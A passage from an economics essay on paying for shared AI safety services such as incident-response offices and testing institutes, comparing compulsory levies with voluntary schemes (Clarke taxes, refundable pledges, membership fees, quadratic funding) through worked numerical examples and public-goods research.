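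Later work has tried to return as much of the surplus as possible. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) gives a mechanism for three or more users that always leads to the efficient decision, makes honesty a dominant strategy, never runs a deficit and limits how much money is wasted. It does not guarantee voluntary participation, so an authority might still need the power to stop users from opting out.

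### D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet: balancing the budget

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, described a mechanism that balances the budget but has a weaker guarantee of honesty, in which a firm does best by telling the truth provided it expects the others to do so. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) points out that this requires the probabilities of each firm's possible values to be common knowledge.

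If the firms again pay equal shares of 6.50, the incident office brings a net gain of 3.50 to a firm that values it at 10 and a net loss of 2.50 to a firm that values it at 4. Each firm then reports its value and receives a bonus equal to the other firm's expected net gain or loss, given that report.

- If a firm reports 10, the office opens for certain. The other firm is equally likely to gain 3.50 or lose 2.50, so the bonus is 0.50.
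- If it reports 4, the office opens only when the other firm wants it. The other firm gains 3.50 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the bonus is 1.75.

Each firm pays the other's bonus. If one reports 10 and the other 4, the first receives a bonus of 0.50 and pays the second a bonus of 1.75. In total, the first pays 7.75 and the second pays 5.25. If their reports are the same, the bonuses cancel out. The payments always add up to 13 when the office opens and to zero when it doesn't.

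Like Groves's payments, the bonus gives each firm a reason to care about the other's result, but on average instead of case by case. A firm with a value of 10 expects to gain 2.875 if it is honest and 2.375 if it claims 4. But a firm with a value of 4 still expects to lose 0.625. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) confirms that mechanisms of this kind do not guarantee voluntary participation once firms know their own values.

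The table compares the rules. Its last column assumes honest reports.

| Rule | Each pays if both report 10 | If only one reports 10: it pays / the other pays | Money left over (+) or missing (−) | Does honesty pay? | Expected result for a firm with value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in proportion to reports | 6.50 | 9.29 / 3.71 | None | No | +0.14 |
| Lowest report that would have been enough | 4.00 | 10.00 / 4.00 | −5 if both report 10, +1 if one does | Yes | 0 |
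| Groves, no extra charge | 3.00 | 9.00 / 3.00 | −7 if both report 10, −1 if one does | Yes | +0.50 |
| Clarke, with equal shares | 6.50 | 9.00 / 6.50 | +2.50 if one reports 10 | Yes | −1.25 |
| D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet | 6.50 | 7.75 / 5.25 | None | Yes, if the other firm is honest | −0.625 |
| Compulsory equal shares | 6.50 | 6.50 / 6.50 | None | Yes | −1.25 |

### What has to give

The general result concerns four aims: the efficient decision in every case, honest reports, payments that cover the cost, and voluntary participation. No mechanism can guarantee all four under these assumptions:

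- Each firm's value is independent of the others' and can lie anywhere between zero and some maximum.
- Everybody knows the odds, but only the firm knows its own value.
- Firms care only about their benefit minus their payment, and an uncertain gain is worth its average to them.
- The service might or might not be worth its cost, depending on the values.
- Each firm decides whether to take part after learning its value, and gets nothing if it stays out.

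The last assumption favours voluntary schemes. Neither firm in the example would pay 13 alone, so a firm that refuses to join goes without the office. With the testing laboratory, however, B can free ride on A, so a voluntary scheme would have to offer B at least as much as it gets by free riding. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proved that when everyone must agree, the chance of approving a worthwhile project can fall towards zero as the group grows.

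The two developers could keep participation voluntary by accepting a slightly worse decision. Suppose that when exactly one firm reports 10, they open the office only 70% of the time, charging that firm 9 and the other 4. A firm with a value of 10 then expects 2.10 whether it reports honestly or understates its value, because understating increases the risk of losing the office. The low-value firm breaks even, and the payments cover the cost.

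The firms' average gain under this rule is 2.10, against 2.25 with the right decision every time. No voluntary mechanism can do better in this example, so compulsion could add at most 0.15, before its own costs. The impossibility result therefore doesn't show that voluntary provision will fail badly. But the rule would be hard to stick to. Three times in ten, the two firms would learn that the office was worth 14 to them and then have to give it up to save 13.

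### How much outside money would be needed

A government or a charity could also make up the shortfall. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, calculate how large a deficit an outside funder would face if it insisted on efficiency, honesty as a dominant strategy and voluntary participation. Most of their paper is about trade between buyers and sellers, but they extend the analysis to public goods. With n firms, the lowest possible average deficit is

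(n − 1) × W − (W₋₁ + W₋₂ + … + W₋ₙ)

where W is the average net gain from the service, and W₋ᵢ is what the average net gain would be without firm i, at the same cost. If there are two firms and neither would ever buy the service alone, the terms in brackets are zero and the deficit is simply W. An outside funder would have to contribute as much, on average, as the service is worth over and above its cost.

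For example, suppose an office costs 12 and each firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The office is worth opening half the time, so its expected cost is 6. The average net gain and the average deficit are both 2, so the funder pays a third of the expected cost.

This is a much larger share than the roughly 8% in the example with values of 4 and 10, where the smallest shortfall was 0.75 out of 9.75. The formula doesn't apply to that example because it assumes a continuous range of values, and keeping a firm honest costs more when it can choose from many possible lies.

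A funder with a fixed budget also needs to know the largest possible deficit. Under Groves's payments with no extra charge, the deficit reaches 12 when both firms value the service at 12, because neither pays anything. Le and colleagues show how to choose the charges to keep the deficit as close to its average as possible. In their example of one buyer and one seller, this cuts the largest deficit by three quarters without changing the average. The public-good formula gives the same proportional cut for the two firms here, from 12 to 3.

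Clarke's tax with equal shares achieves this if the funder also pays each firm a fixed 1.50. Clarke's tax never runs a deficit, so the funder loses at most the two payments. Each payment is just large enough that a firm with no use for the office doesn't expect to lose by taking part.

It would be hard to persuade taxpayers to fund such a scheme for frontier AI, because the subsidy would in effect pay some of the world's richest companies to admit what a safety service was worth to them. Raising the money through taxes would also carry an excess burden.

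### Signing before firms know their values

The conflict can disappear if the firms commit before they learn their values. Le and colleagues prove that if the firms' average values add up to at least the cost, a mechanism can be efficient, make honesty a dominant strategy and never run a deficit, while every firm expects to gain when it signs. In the incident-office example, the averages add up to 14, which exceeds the cost of 13, and splitting the cost equally is enough. A firm that doesn't yet know its value is equally likely to have a high value, and gain 3.50 every time, or a low value, and lose 1.25 on average, so it expects to gain 1.125.

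Kim doubts that firms can be relied on not to know their values when they choose a mechanism. He shows that even a tiny chance that they do know widens the set of mechanisms they might reasonably pick, so the one that looks best to firms without this knowledge is no longer the only sensible choice. Firms may also try to renegotiate once they learn their values.

Firms can lose a service that everyone knows to be worthwhile when one of them holds out for a better deal. The numbers from the example can illustrate a case that Kim analyses. One firm's value is publicly known to be 10, while the other's may be 4 or 10, so the office is always worth at least 14. The first firm could offer to pay 9, leaving 4 for the second, and be sure of gaining 1. But if it has all the bargaining power, it does better to demand 10 from the second firm and refuse to go ahead otherwise. Half the time, the second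 firm's value is 10 and it accepts, so the first firm gains 7, for an average gain of 3.50. The other half of the time, the second firm refuses, and they lose an office that both would have been glad to share at the right price.

Frontier developers probably know better what some shared services are worth to them than what other services are. A company with a large testing team can tell that it has little need for outside evaluators, but it is much less able to predict whether it will be the next to need help with a serious incident. An early agreement is therefore more plausible for incident response than for testing. However, the agreement would have to bind members even after they learned what the service was worth to them, because a firm whose value turned out to be 4 would want to leave.

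## How group size and shared knowledge change the case

With two developers and an incident office that cost $13 million, the best voluntary rule captured almost all of the possible gain. Now suppose there are many firms. Each still values the office at $4 million or $10 million with equal probability, and the office costs $6.5 million per firm. The average value is $7 million per firm, so a large group can be almost certain that the office is worth having.

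### From two firms to a hundred

Write Q₁₀ for the chance that the office opens if a firm reports 10, and Q₄ for the chance if it reports 4. By the same reasoning as with two firms, a firm with a value of 4 will pay at most 4Q₄ on average, and a firm with a value of 10 will pay at most 10Q₁₀ − 6Q₄. These payments cover the cost only if

½(4Q₄) + ½(10Q₁₀ − 6Q₄) ≥ 6.5 × ½(Q₄ + Q₁₀), which simplifies to Q₁₀ ≥ 2.43 × Q₄

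A firm that reports 10 instead of 4 must make the office almost two and a half times as likely to open. With two firms, each report has enough influence to do that. With 100 firms, the office is worth opening when at least 42 of them value it at 10. One firm's report changes that decision only if exactly 41 of the other 99 have reported 10, which happens just under 2% of the time. A firm that values the office at 10 can therefore claim 4 with little risk of losing it, and won't pay much more than 4. A voluntary scheme could collect at most about 4.06 per firm each time the office opens, which is less than the cost of 6.50.

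Each report has enough weight only if the scheme opens the office very rarely, when about 70 of the 100 firms report 10. The table shows the best result any voluntary scheme could achieve in this example.

| Firms | Chance that the office is worth its cost | Chance that it opens under the best voluntary scheme | Share of the possible net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 93% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 87% |
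| 10 | 62% | 22% | 57% |
| 20 | 75% | 7% | 22% |
| 100 | 96% | 0.003% | Almost none |

(The second column dips at first because in a small group one firm can tip the total either way.)

The table illustrates Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem, which requires only independent values, a unanimous decision and some very mild conditions. They also give an example in which the chance of the project going ahead falls to zero as the group grows, even though everyone knows from the start that it is worthwhile.

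Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, reached the same result for bargaining over pollution, where people have a reason to exaggerate the harm they would suffer. Werner Güth and Martin Hellwig had earlier studied a public good sold by a monopolist. Their main finding, summarized in their follow-up paper, *Competition versus Monopoly in the Supply of Public Goods* (1986), was that the monopolist keeps the supply artificially scarce, much as it would with a private good.

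Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, cite American oil fields as a case where agreement was slow. Companies that share an oil field generally agree that they would gain by running it as a single unit. Yet as late as 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not fully unified. An oil field is a common resource, not a public good, but the owners faced a similar problem because each knew more than the others about its own share of the gain.

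### Does the cost grow with the group?

The result depends heavily on the office costing 6.50 per firm. Suppose instead that the office costs 13 in total, however many firms use it. Four firms paying 4 each would raise 16, and ten firms would need to pay only 1.30 each. Every firm values the office at 4 or more, so nobody has to find out which firms value it at 10.

Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, studied goods whose costs don't depend on the number of users. As the group grows, voluntary supply approaches the efficient amount if that amount has an upper limit. If the efficient amount instead rises without limit as more users join, voluntary supply may also grow but become a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

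A published test method is such a good, since it costs the same to produce whether ten companies read it or ten thousand. The cost of a shared service grows with the group only if each new firm adds work, for example when an office that sends threat warnings has to monitor every member's software. The theorem is therefore least relevant to the services closest to pure public goods.

However, a low fixed cost does not stop firms from refusing to pay. In the theorem, every firm has a veto, so a firm that refuses loses the office too. In reality, if one of ten firms withheld its 1.30, the other nine would probably cover it. Hidden values would no longer be an obstacle, but the firms would be in the same position as Bob and Sally with their radio station.

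### Learning one firm's value from the others

The theorem also assumes that each firm's value for the good is independent of the others'. Developers face many of the same dangers, so this assumption is doubtful. If a new kind of attack makes an incident office valuable to one developer, it probably makes it valuable to the others too.

An authority can use this connection to design a side bet. In the earlier example with two firms and a cost of 13, suppose each firm thinks the other has the same value as itself with probability two thirds. A law that splits the cost equally then leaves a firm with a value of 4 expecting to lose 0.83. The authority can add a bet in which each firm wins 2.50 if the other reports 4 and pays 2.50 if the other reports 10. A low-value firm expects to gain 0.83 from the bet, cancelling its loss. A high-value firm expects to lose 0.83 from the bet but still expects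 a clear gain overall. Each firm's bet depends only on the other's report, so both remain honest. Both firms are willing to take part, the office opens exactly when it should, and the money balances on average.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that bets of this kind work very generally, even when the firms' values are only slightly correlated. But the weaker the correlation, the larger the stakes must be. If the chance of having the same value were 51% instead of two thirds, each firm would have to stake about 61 on an office that costs 13.

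Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, avoids such stakes by paying only the people who would suffer from a polluting plant and never charging them. In his model, large groups can reach the efficient decision with a budget that balances on average. The authority considers the last person's report after hearing from everyone else, so it can estimate that person's value better than any one neighbour could.

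Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, objects that these schemes work only if a firm's beliefs about the others reveal its own value. For example, a developer might have a strong incident team and know that its rivals don't. It values the office at 4 but thinks the other firm's value is probably 10. The side bet then adds 0.83 to an expected loss of 1.67, so the developer refuses to join. Neeman shows that when such firms are possible, the chance of voluntary provision again falls to zero as the group grows, even if values are closely connected.

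Neeman's objection seems the stronger one for AI developers. A company's need for outside help depends on its own staff and on the dangers all developers face, and it may know a good deal about both. A company also seems very unlikely to agree to pay a large sum because of something a competitor said.

### Estimating values from public data

Instead of asking firms for their values, an authority could estimate them from what it can observe, such as revenue, computing power or number of users. Lehrer and Neeman think that surveys may show how values are spread across a group, but that finding out each firm's value is much harder.

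Suppose public records divide the 100 firms into 50 heavy users of AI and 50 light users. Of the heavy users, 45 value the office at 10 and five value it at 4. Of the light users, five value it at 10 and 45 value it at 4. If the law charges heavy users 9 and light users 4, it raises the 650 that the office costs.

| | Equal shares of 6.50 | 9 for heavy users, 4 for light users |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that lose | 50 | 5 |
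| Loss for each of them | 2.50 | 5 |
| Total losses | 125 | 25 |

Using the records makes the levy much fairer overall, but the five firms whose records are misleading lose twice as much as they would under equal shares.

The same records do little for a voluntary scheme in which every firm has a veto. The authority can't tell whether any given heavy user is one of the five, so all 50 can claim to be. Public data would help a voluntary scheme only if they proved that some firms' values could not be as low as 4. Imperfect estimates therefore strengthen the case for compulsion more than the case for voluntary provision.

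### Asking a large group that has to pay

In a large group with independent values, the authority hardly needs to ask firms what the office is worth to them. It knows the average will be close to 7, so it can open the office. It has more to learn when something that affects every firm is uncertain. For example, 30% of firms might value the office at 10 if serious incidents stayed rare, but 70% might if they became common. The average value would then be either 5.80 or 8.20, so it would exceed the cost of 6.50 only if incidents became common.

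In *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, Hellwig (2021) finds that a scheme in this situation can reach the right decision and balance its budget if firms have to take part, but not if each firm can leave after learning what the good is worth to it. Although large numbers hurt voluntary schemes, they make a compulsory scheme easier to run. One firm's answer hardly ever changes the decision, and with equal shares it doesn't affect what the firm pays, so the firm has no reason to lie. The surplus that Clarke's tax collects also shrinks towards zero, because single answers so rarely change the decision.

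But firms can lie together. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, give an example with a cost of 4 per head. Thirty per cent of people value the good at 10, and the others value it at 3 or at nothing. The good is worth its cost if more than a third of the whole population values it at 3. Those people would each lose 1 from the project, which goes ahead only if they answer honestly. None of them can stop it alone, but they can if they all agree to answer "nothing".

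Bierbrauer and Hellwig conclude that only decisions made by counting votes for and against are safe from such agreements. In their example, however, a vote would always split 30% to 70%, whether or not the project was worthwhile. A trade association could easily organise such an agreement, which is a reason to be careful about consulting one to set the size of a service.

### Agreeing before firms know their values

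As with the two firms in the previous section, 100 firms might accept equal shares if they signed before learning their values. A firm that doesn't know its value is equally likely to gain 3.50 or lose 2.50 when the office opens, so it gains 0.50 on average. The number of firms no longer matters, because no firm yet knows a value it could hide.

Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the legitimacy of coercion for the financing of public goods*, uses this test to ask when people would consent to compulsion. He imagines a bridge that some people will cross often and others rarely. Before they know which group they will be in, everyone may prefer a rule that makes all of them pay, but only if the bridge's provider acts in their interest. If the provider would keep the gains for itself, they do better with voluntary payment, because the provider must then leave them some of the gains to get them to join.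 Bierbrauer finds that voluntary payment can be better for them when the provider seeks to maximise its profit.

The incident office has little room to overspend. The average gain of 0.50 is less than 8% of the 6.50 that each firm pays, so if the office spent 8% more than it needed to and passed on the bill, the average firm would be better off without it.

Real firms are seldom this ignorant of their own position. A charge that lasts many years comes closer to the ideal than a single payment, because a firm that needs no help this year may need a lot in another. But a firm that expects to need less help than others every year would still object.

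### Organised groups and Olson's large member

So far every firm has had to agree, but often a service needs only some of its users to contribute. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups in which everyone gets the same benefit if enough members act, and each member knows only its own cost of acting. They compare groups whose members decide separately with groups that have an organiser who can't force anyone to act.

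The organiser asks who is willing to help. If too few people volunteer, the organiser calls the project off and nobody bears any cost. If more than enough volunteer, it picks the required number at random. Those it picks have a good reason to turn up, because they know the project will fail without them.

Whether this works in a very large group depends on how fast the required number of contributors grows with group size. With or without an organiser, the chance of success approaches certainty if a group eight times the size needs less than four times as many contributors, and zero if it needs more. But an organiser can greatly slow the decline. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, a group of 10,000 that needs about 500 contributors succeeds more than 20% of the time with an organiser, whereas groups whose members decide separately never succeed once they reach 200 members.

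Suppose an event needs help from three of ten people, each of the ten gains 0.5 if it happens, and each would lose somewhere between 0 and 1 by helping. Everyone would agree to draw lots, since a 30% chance of having to help means an average loss of at most 0.3. But a person who would lose 0.8 by helping would refuse once picked, so the group needs compulsion only to hold its members to what they agreed.

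In follow-up work on efforts that build up over time, Battaglini and Palfrey find that very large groups succeed either immediately or never. If that holds for an industry with thousands of firms, waiting for a weak voluntary scheme to gather members is unlikely to help.

Group size can matter less than inequality among members. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson described small groups in which one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost alone. Firm A was such a member when it paid for two of the testing laboratory's inspectors, although the group needed five. Olson noted that in such groups the small members tend to exploit the large one.

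### Developers and deployers

Frontier developers resemble the small groups because there are only a handful of them, they know one another, and some are large enough to pay for a useful service on their own, as OpenAI did when it supplied the credits for METR's investigation. In the example with five firms, the best voluntary scheme achieves 87% of the possible gain. Compulsion could add at most about 0.5 a year, roughly 3% of the levy's average revenue, and collecting the levy might well cost more than that.

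So hidden values are a weak argument for making frontier developers pay. A better one is that a developer may refuse to pay and still benefit, for instance by reading what a testing institute publishes. Having few developers helps with this problem too, since the others will notice who hasn't paid. But it also makes it easier for developers to agree on what to tell an authority.

By contrast, the thousands of firms that deploy these models in their own products, such as hospital chains and software companies, each gain too little from a shared safety body to pay for it alone. Each can truthfully say that its own contribution makes no difference. If the service is a published warning or standard, the cost per firm may be so small that nearly all of them would gain by paying it. How much each firm privately values the service then matters little, and the difficulty is getting them to pay. If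 each additional firm served adds to the cost, as with hands-on help, the large-group theorem applies fully to a fund that everyone must agree to. But the provider can then usually exclude firms that don't pay and sell the help directly.

Anyone judging a particular proposal would need to collect these facts:

1. The number of firms that benefit, and how unequal their benefits are. If one firm gains more than the whole cost, some of the service will probably exist without a law.
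2. How much the cost rises when another firm joins.
3. The lowest value that a firm could plausibly claim. If that value multiplied by the number of firms covers the cost, a flat charge can pay for the service without anyone's having to report a value.
4. How well public records predict each firm's value, and how many firms they would misjudge.
5. Whether firms already know how much they will need the service. Past incidents and the size of their own safety teams would be evidence of this.
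6. How many contributors would be enough, and whether the body would really close if it had too few.
7. Whether the firms have an association through which they could coordinate their answers.

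## What voluntary arrangements can achieve

Thousands of companies that deploy AI models can't all bargain with one another over a shared service. But a would-be provider can make paying more attractive, for instance by excluding companies that don't pay or by refunding contributions if too few sign up.

### Charging for membership

Exclusion gives a firm a reason to admit that it values a service, because a firm that claims a low value may lose access. *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) describes an auction-like rule that always covers the cost and gives nobody a reason to lie.

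A rule with these properties might work as follows. Suppose a service costs $12 million and is worth $8 million, $6 million, $5 million and $2 million to four firms. The organiser first asks each firm for an equal share, $3 million. The fourth firm refuses and loses access, so the organiser asks the other three for $4 million each, and they accept. None of the three could have paid less by pretending to value the service less, because refusing to pay $4 million would have meant losing access. However, the fourth firm goes without a service worth $2 million to it, when serving it would have added nothing to the cost.

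This waste can be large. Suppose 1,000 companies could use an incident service that costs $2.4 million a year regardless of how many use it. Its value to each company is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, so it is worth about $5 million in total. The lowest fee that covers the cost is $4,000, which about 600 companies will pay.

| Arrangement | Companies served | Money raised | Value to those served | Net gain to society |
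|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership at $4,000 | 600 | $2.4 million | $4.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Membership at $5,000 | 500 | $2.5 million | $3.75 million | $1.35 million |
| Equal levy of $2,400 | 1,000 | $2.4 million | $5 million | $2.6 million |

The 400 companies that stay out at $4,000 would have gained a total of $800,000 from the service. A provider seeking the largest profit would charge $5,000 and exclude 100 more. Under the levy, every company gets the service, but about 240 would pay more than it is worth to them.

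More elaborate pricing would hardly improve on the $4,000 fee. Norman (2002) shows in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* that in a large group, a fixed fee is close to the best any voluntary scheme can do, because one user barely affects the supply. Norman adds that this result no longer holds if the organiser can force people to pay or has outside funding.

A membership fee can fail to fund a service that is worth more than it costs. No fee in this example can raise more than $2.5 million, so a service costing $3 million would get no voluntary funding even though it was worth $5 million. But if 10,000 companies shared the original cost of $2.4 million, a fee of about $246 would cover it and shut out only one company in 40. Dearden likewise finds that his rule wastes less as more users share a fixed cost. So membership suits a service with many users and a fixed cost,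 provided that shutting out the few who don't join doesn't endanger the members, as it might with threat warnings.

### Pledges with refunds

Even when nobody can be excluded from a good, an organiser can make each person's payment depend on whether others pay. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who helps to build it gains 900 if enough others help, but loses 100 if they don't. If he stays at home, he gains 950 if enough others help and nothing if they don't.

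He therefore has two reasons not to help: his work may be wasted, and he does better if the others do it for him. The mayor can remove the risk of wasted work by promising to start only if enough people turn up. If she promises to start only if everybody turns up, he also can't free ride, because the others won't start without him.

Pledges of money can work in the same way. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyses a scheme in which people pledge whatever amount they like, and a collector returns the money if the total falls short of the cost. Suppose two firms each value an office at $10 million, both know this, and the office costs $13 million. If each pledges $6.5 million, neither can reduce its pledge without losing the office.

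Both firms could also pledge nothing, since neither would pay $13 million alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by supposing that each firm allows for a small chance that the other will pledge something by mistake. Pledging is then worthwhile, because a refundable pledge costs nothing. Under that assumption, every equilibrium of their game is efficient. Tabarrok is less optimistic. If signing up takes even a little trouble, a firm that expects the other to stay away won't bother, and the other can reason likewise, so pessimism can be self-fulfilling.

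Refunds also work less well when the amount of the service can vary. If a collector buys as much as the pledges allow, a firm that withholds a dollar loses only its own benefit from a dollar's worth of service. Bagnoli and Lipman suggest holding several rounds of pledges instead. In the testing laboratory example, Firm A would hire two inspectors on its own. The firms could then hold a separate drive for each further inspector, with A pledging $50,000, B $30,000 and C $20,000 each time. They would end up with five inspectors, the efficient number, and all three firms would be better off than when A paid alone. But to decide what to pledge, they would need to know how much each firm values an additional inspector.

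Bagnoli and Lipman acknowledge that too little may be provided when contributors hide how much they value the good. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, study refundable pledges when contributors hide their values and are also unsure of the cost. If every cost in a wide range is equally likely, each contributor's best pledge is half the difference between its own value and the total it expects the others to pledge.

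Suppose two firms each value an office at $4 million or $10 million with equal probability, and the office may cost anything up to $20 million. Under this formula, a low-value firm pledges about $0.8 million and a high-value firm about $3.8 million. The pledges cover the cost 23% of the time, although the office is worth its cost 70% of the time. Adding a third firm with the same odds would raise expected total pledges only from $4.7 million to $5.3 million, because each firm would rely more on the others.

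When people know the cost, refundable pledges can sometimes do as well as any voluntary scheme, according to earlier work that Barbieri and Malueg review. But worse equilibria always exist too, and the rules don't prevent people from ending up in one.

### Paying people when a drive fails

Tabarrok proposes to overcome pessimism by paying everyone who signed if the drive fails. Suppose five firms each value a service at $10 million, and the service costs $30 million. The organiser offers to build it for $6 million from each firm, but only if all five sign. If any firm refuses, the organiser pays $0.5 million to each firm that signed.

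| | The other four all sign | At least one of the others refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The firm signs | Gains $4 million | Gains $0.5 million |
| The firm refuses | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

Each firm does better by signing whatever the others do, so all five sign and the organiser never has to pay. However, this works only if the organiser is willing to abandon a worthwhile project when one firm refuses. If the firms expect her to ask the other four for $7.5 million each instead, every firm would rather be the one that refuses and gets the service free.

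The scheme is weakened further when the organiser does not know how much each person values the good. Tabarrok gives an example in which each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an organiser seeking profit requires about half the group to sign. The drive then succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. By his formula, the organiser of a group of 100 would expect a profit of about 2 from a good worth 50 to the group, which leaves little to cover the cost of an expensive good. The organiser also has to promise a payment on failure about as large as the price, and would owe it about half the time.

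Buterin and colleagues object that the scheme works only for a good that has no value below a certain size and gains none from growing beyond it. A dike may come close to this, but a testing programme with 90% of its planned budget would probably still provide most of its benefits, so each firm would know that its own contribution wasn't essential.

### Matching and quadratic funding

A sponsor can encourage contributions by adding to them. If the sponsor matched gifts to the testing laboratory dollar for dollar, A would pay only $50,000 per inspector. A would hire at least four, and a fifth would be worth exactly what A paid for it. B and C would still pay nothing.

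One-for-one matching works well here because A receives half the benefit of the fifth inspector. Among 100 equal firms, each would receive 1% of the benefit, and the sponsor would have to add $99 to every dollar a firm contributed. The right matching rate therefore depends on how the benefits are spread, which the sponsor may not know.

Buterin and colleagues propose a formula that adjusts the match automatically. Under quadratic funding, a project receives

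F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions and F is the total funding, including the sponsor's share. Many small contributions attract a much larger match than a single large one, because small contributors receive little of the benefit themselves and are the most tempted to free ride. If there is only one contributor, the project gets what that contributor gave and no more.

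In the laboratory, the formula leads A to give $125,000, B $45,000 and C $20,000. The square roots of 125, 45 and 20 add up to about 22.4, and the square of that is 500, so the laboratory receives $500,000 and can hire five inspectors. At that point, another dollar from A would add $2 to the budget, one from B $3.33 and one from C $5. Since A receives 50% of the benefit of the fifth inspector, B 30% and C 20%, each gets a dollar's worth of benefit from its last dollar and has no reason to give more or less.

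The firms give only $190,000 of this, so the sponsor has to pay the other $310,000. With 100 equal firms, the sponsor would pay 99% of the cost, and the contributions would be little more than a way of voting on how to spend the sponsor's money. If the sponsor got the money back by charging the firms, it would need the power to collect, and the scheme would become a levy.

A sponsor with a limited budget can apply the formula to only part of the funding. If it covers a tenth, a project with many small contributors grows until another dollar would bring them a combined benefit of about $10. The project is still seriously underfunded, but without the sponsor, 100 equal firms would stop contributing when another dollar would bring them a combined benefit of $100.

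Cheating is a more serious threat. Even when the sponsor applies the formula to only a tenth of the funding, Buterin and colleagues calculate that one person posing as 20 contributors could at least double her money. Companies can easily create subsidiaries, so a sponsor would have to check who owns each contributor.

Collusion among separate contributors is harder to sustain. In one of Buterin and colleagues' examples, 100 people each contribute $1,000 and split the $1 million they receive in return. A member who secretly contributed nothing would be $801 better off, so the group would need to monitor its members. A few large developers could probably do that more easily than 100 strangers.

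### Talking before paying

Contributors may do better if they talk first. Silva (2020), in *Should the government provide public goods if it cannot commit?*, describes two people who might share a good that costs 1.5 and is worth between 0 and 1 to each of them. Each announces whether the good is worth at least 0.75 to them. If both say yes, each pays 0.75, and otherwise nobody pays. Once both have said yes, neither can pay less without losing the good. Someone who values the good at less than 0.75 has no reason to say yes, because the payment would be more than it is worth to them.

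If all values are equally likely, voluntary contributors buy the good half as often as they should. But they mostly miss cases where the gain is small, so they still capture three quarters of the possible gain.

Silva compares this arrangement with a central planner who wants to help everyone but can't commit to a rule in advance. She will always fund the good if people's answers show that she can do so without making anyone worse off, so people who expect this have more reason to understate how much they value it. Voluntary contributors can let the project fail, which gives them more reason to be honest. Silva proves that if the planner also cares about fairness, contributors who talk first can match any result she could achieve without leaving anyone worse off.

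The theorem applies when the good is all or nothing and people's values for it are independent. The contributors may also fail to reach the good result, since ignoring the talk and paying nothing is always an equilibrium. If the good in the example came in ten equal steps, neither person would pay more than 0.1, and together they could afford only one step.

A levy can also leave some firms worse off for the sake of a larger total gain, which Silva's comparison rules out. And a legislature can write the charge into a statute that is hard to change. So Silva's result is a better argument against a regulator who sets charges case by case, after hearing from the firms, than against a levy fixed by law.

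### What people do in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot by 60% and divides it equally, so each token put in returns 0.4 to every member. If everybody gives everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but a person who keeps all 20 while the others give theirs ends up with 44.

In public goods experiments, people who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of these experiments found that people usually start by giving 40% to 60% of their tokens, but give less as they repeat the game. A voluntary fund's first-year results may therefore be a poor guide to its results in later years.

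In *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Zelmer (2001) screened 349 studies and pooled the results of 28, which covered 711 groups. People gave more when each token they contributed returned more to them, when they could communicate and when they stayed in the same group throughout. These findings are encouraging for voluntary arrangements among frontier developers, who know one another and will meet again, but less so for arrangements among thousands of deployers.

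In other experiments, the group gets nothing unless contributions reach a threshold. People in these experiments give more when the benefit is large relative to the cost. Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, found that a money-back guarantee made groups more likely to reach the threshold, which is consistent with the theory of refundable pledges.

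In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to submit to penalties. Their 84 participants, in seven sets of 12, could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another, or a group without those powers. Most avoided the group with penalties at first, but it later outgrew the other and earned more.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The results met every criterion the researchers had set in advance in five of the laboratories, and were weaker but still favoured the group with penalties in the other two.

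In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) let people in groups of four set up an institution that would punish members who didn't contribute fully. Anyone could stay out and still share the benefits. Although some members can in theory gain by going ahead without the rest, people mostly refused to do so unless everyone joined. If companies behave the same way, one conspicuous holdout could prevent a scheme that would have benefited the others.

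The participants in such experiments are mostly students playing for small sums, so the results may overstate or understate how much companies would cooperate. A student may give a few dollars out of generosity, but a manager has to justify spending millions to shareholders. Companies also have less freedom to punish those that don't contribute, because competitors that jointly cut off a rival risk breaking antitrust law. On the other hand, companies deal with one another for years, care about their reputations and can sign contracts, all of which give them reasons to cooperate that students lack.

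Participants in these experiments also usually know exactly what the common pot is worth to everyone, so the results are better evidence about whether people refuse to pay than about whether they hide what they gain. The results support the view that a small group can sustain some voluntary funding, especially if it can penalise free riders, but the percentages are not a sound basis for predicting what a company would give.

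### Signs that a voluntary scheme has failed

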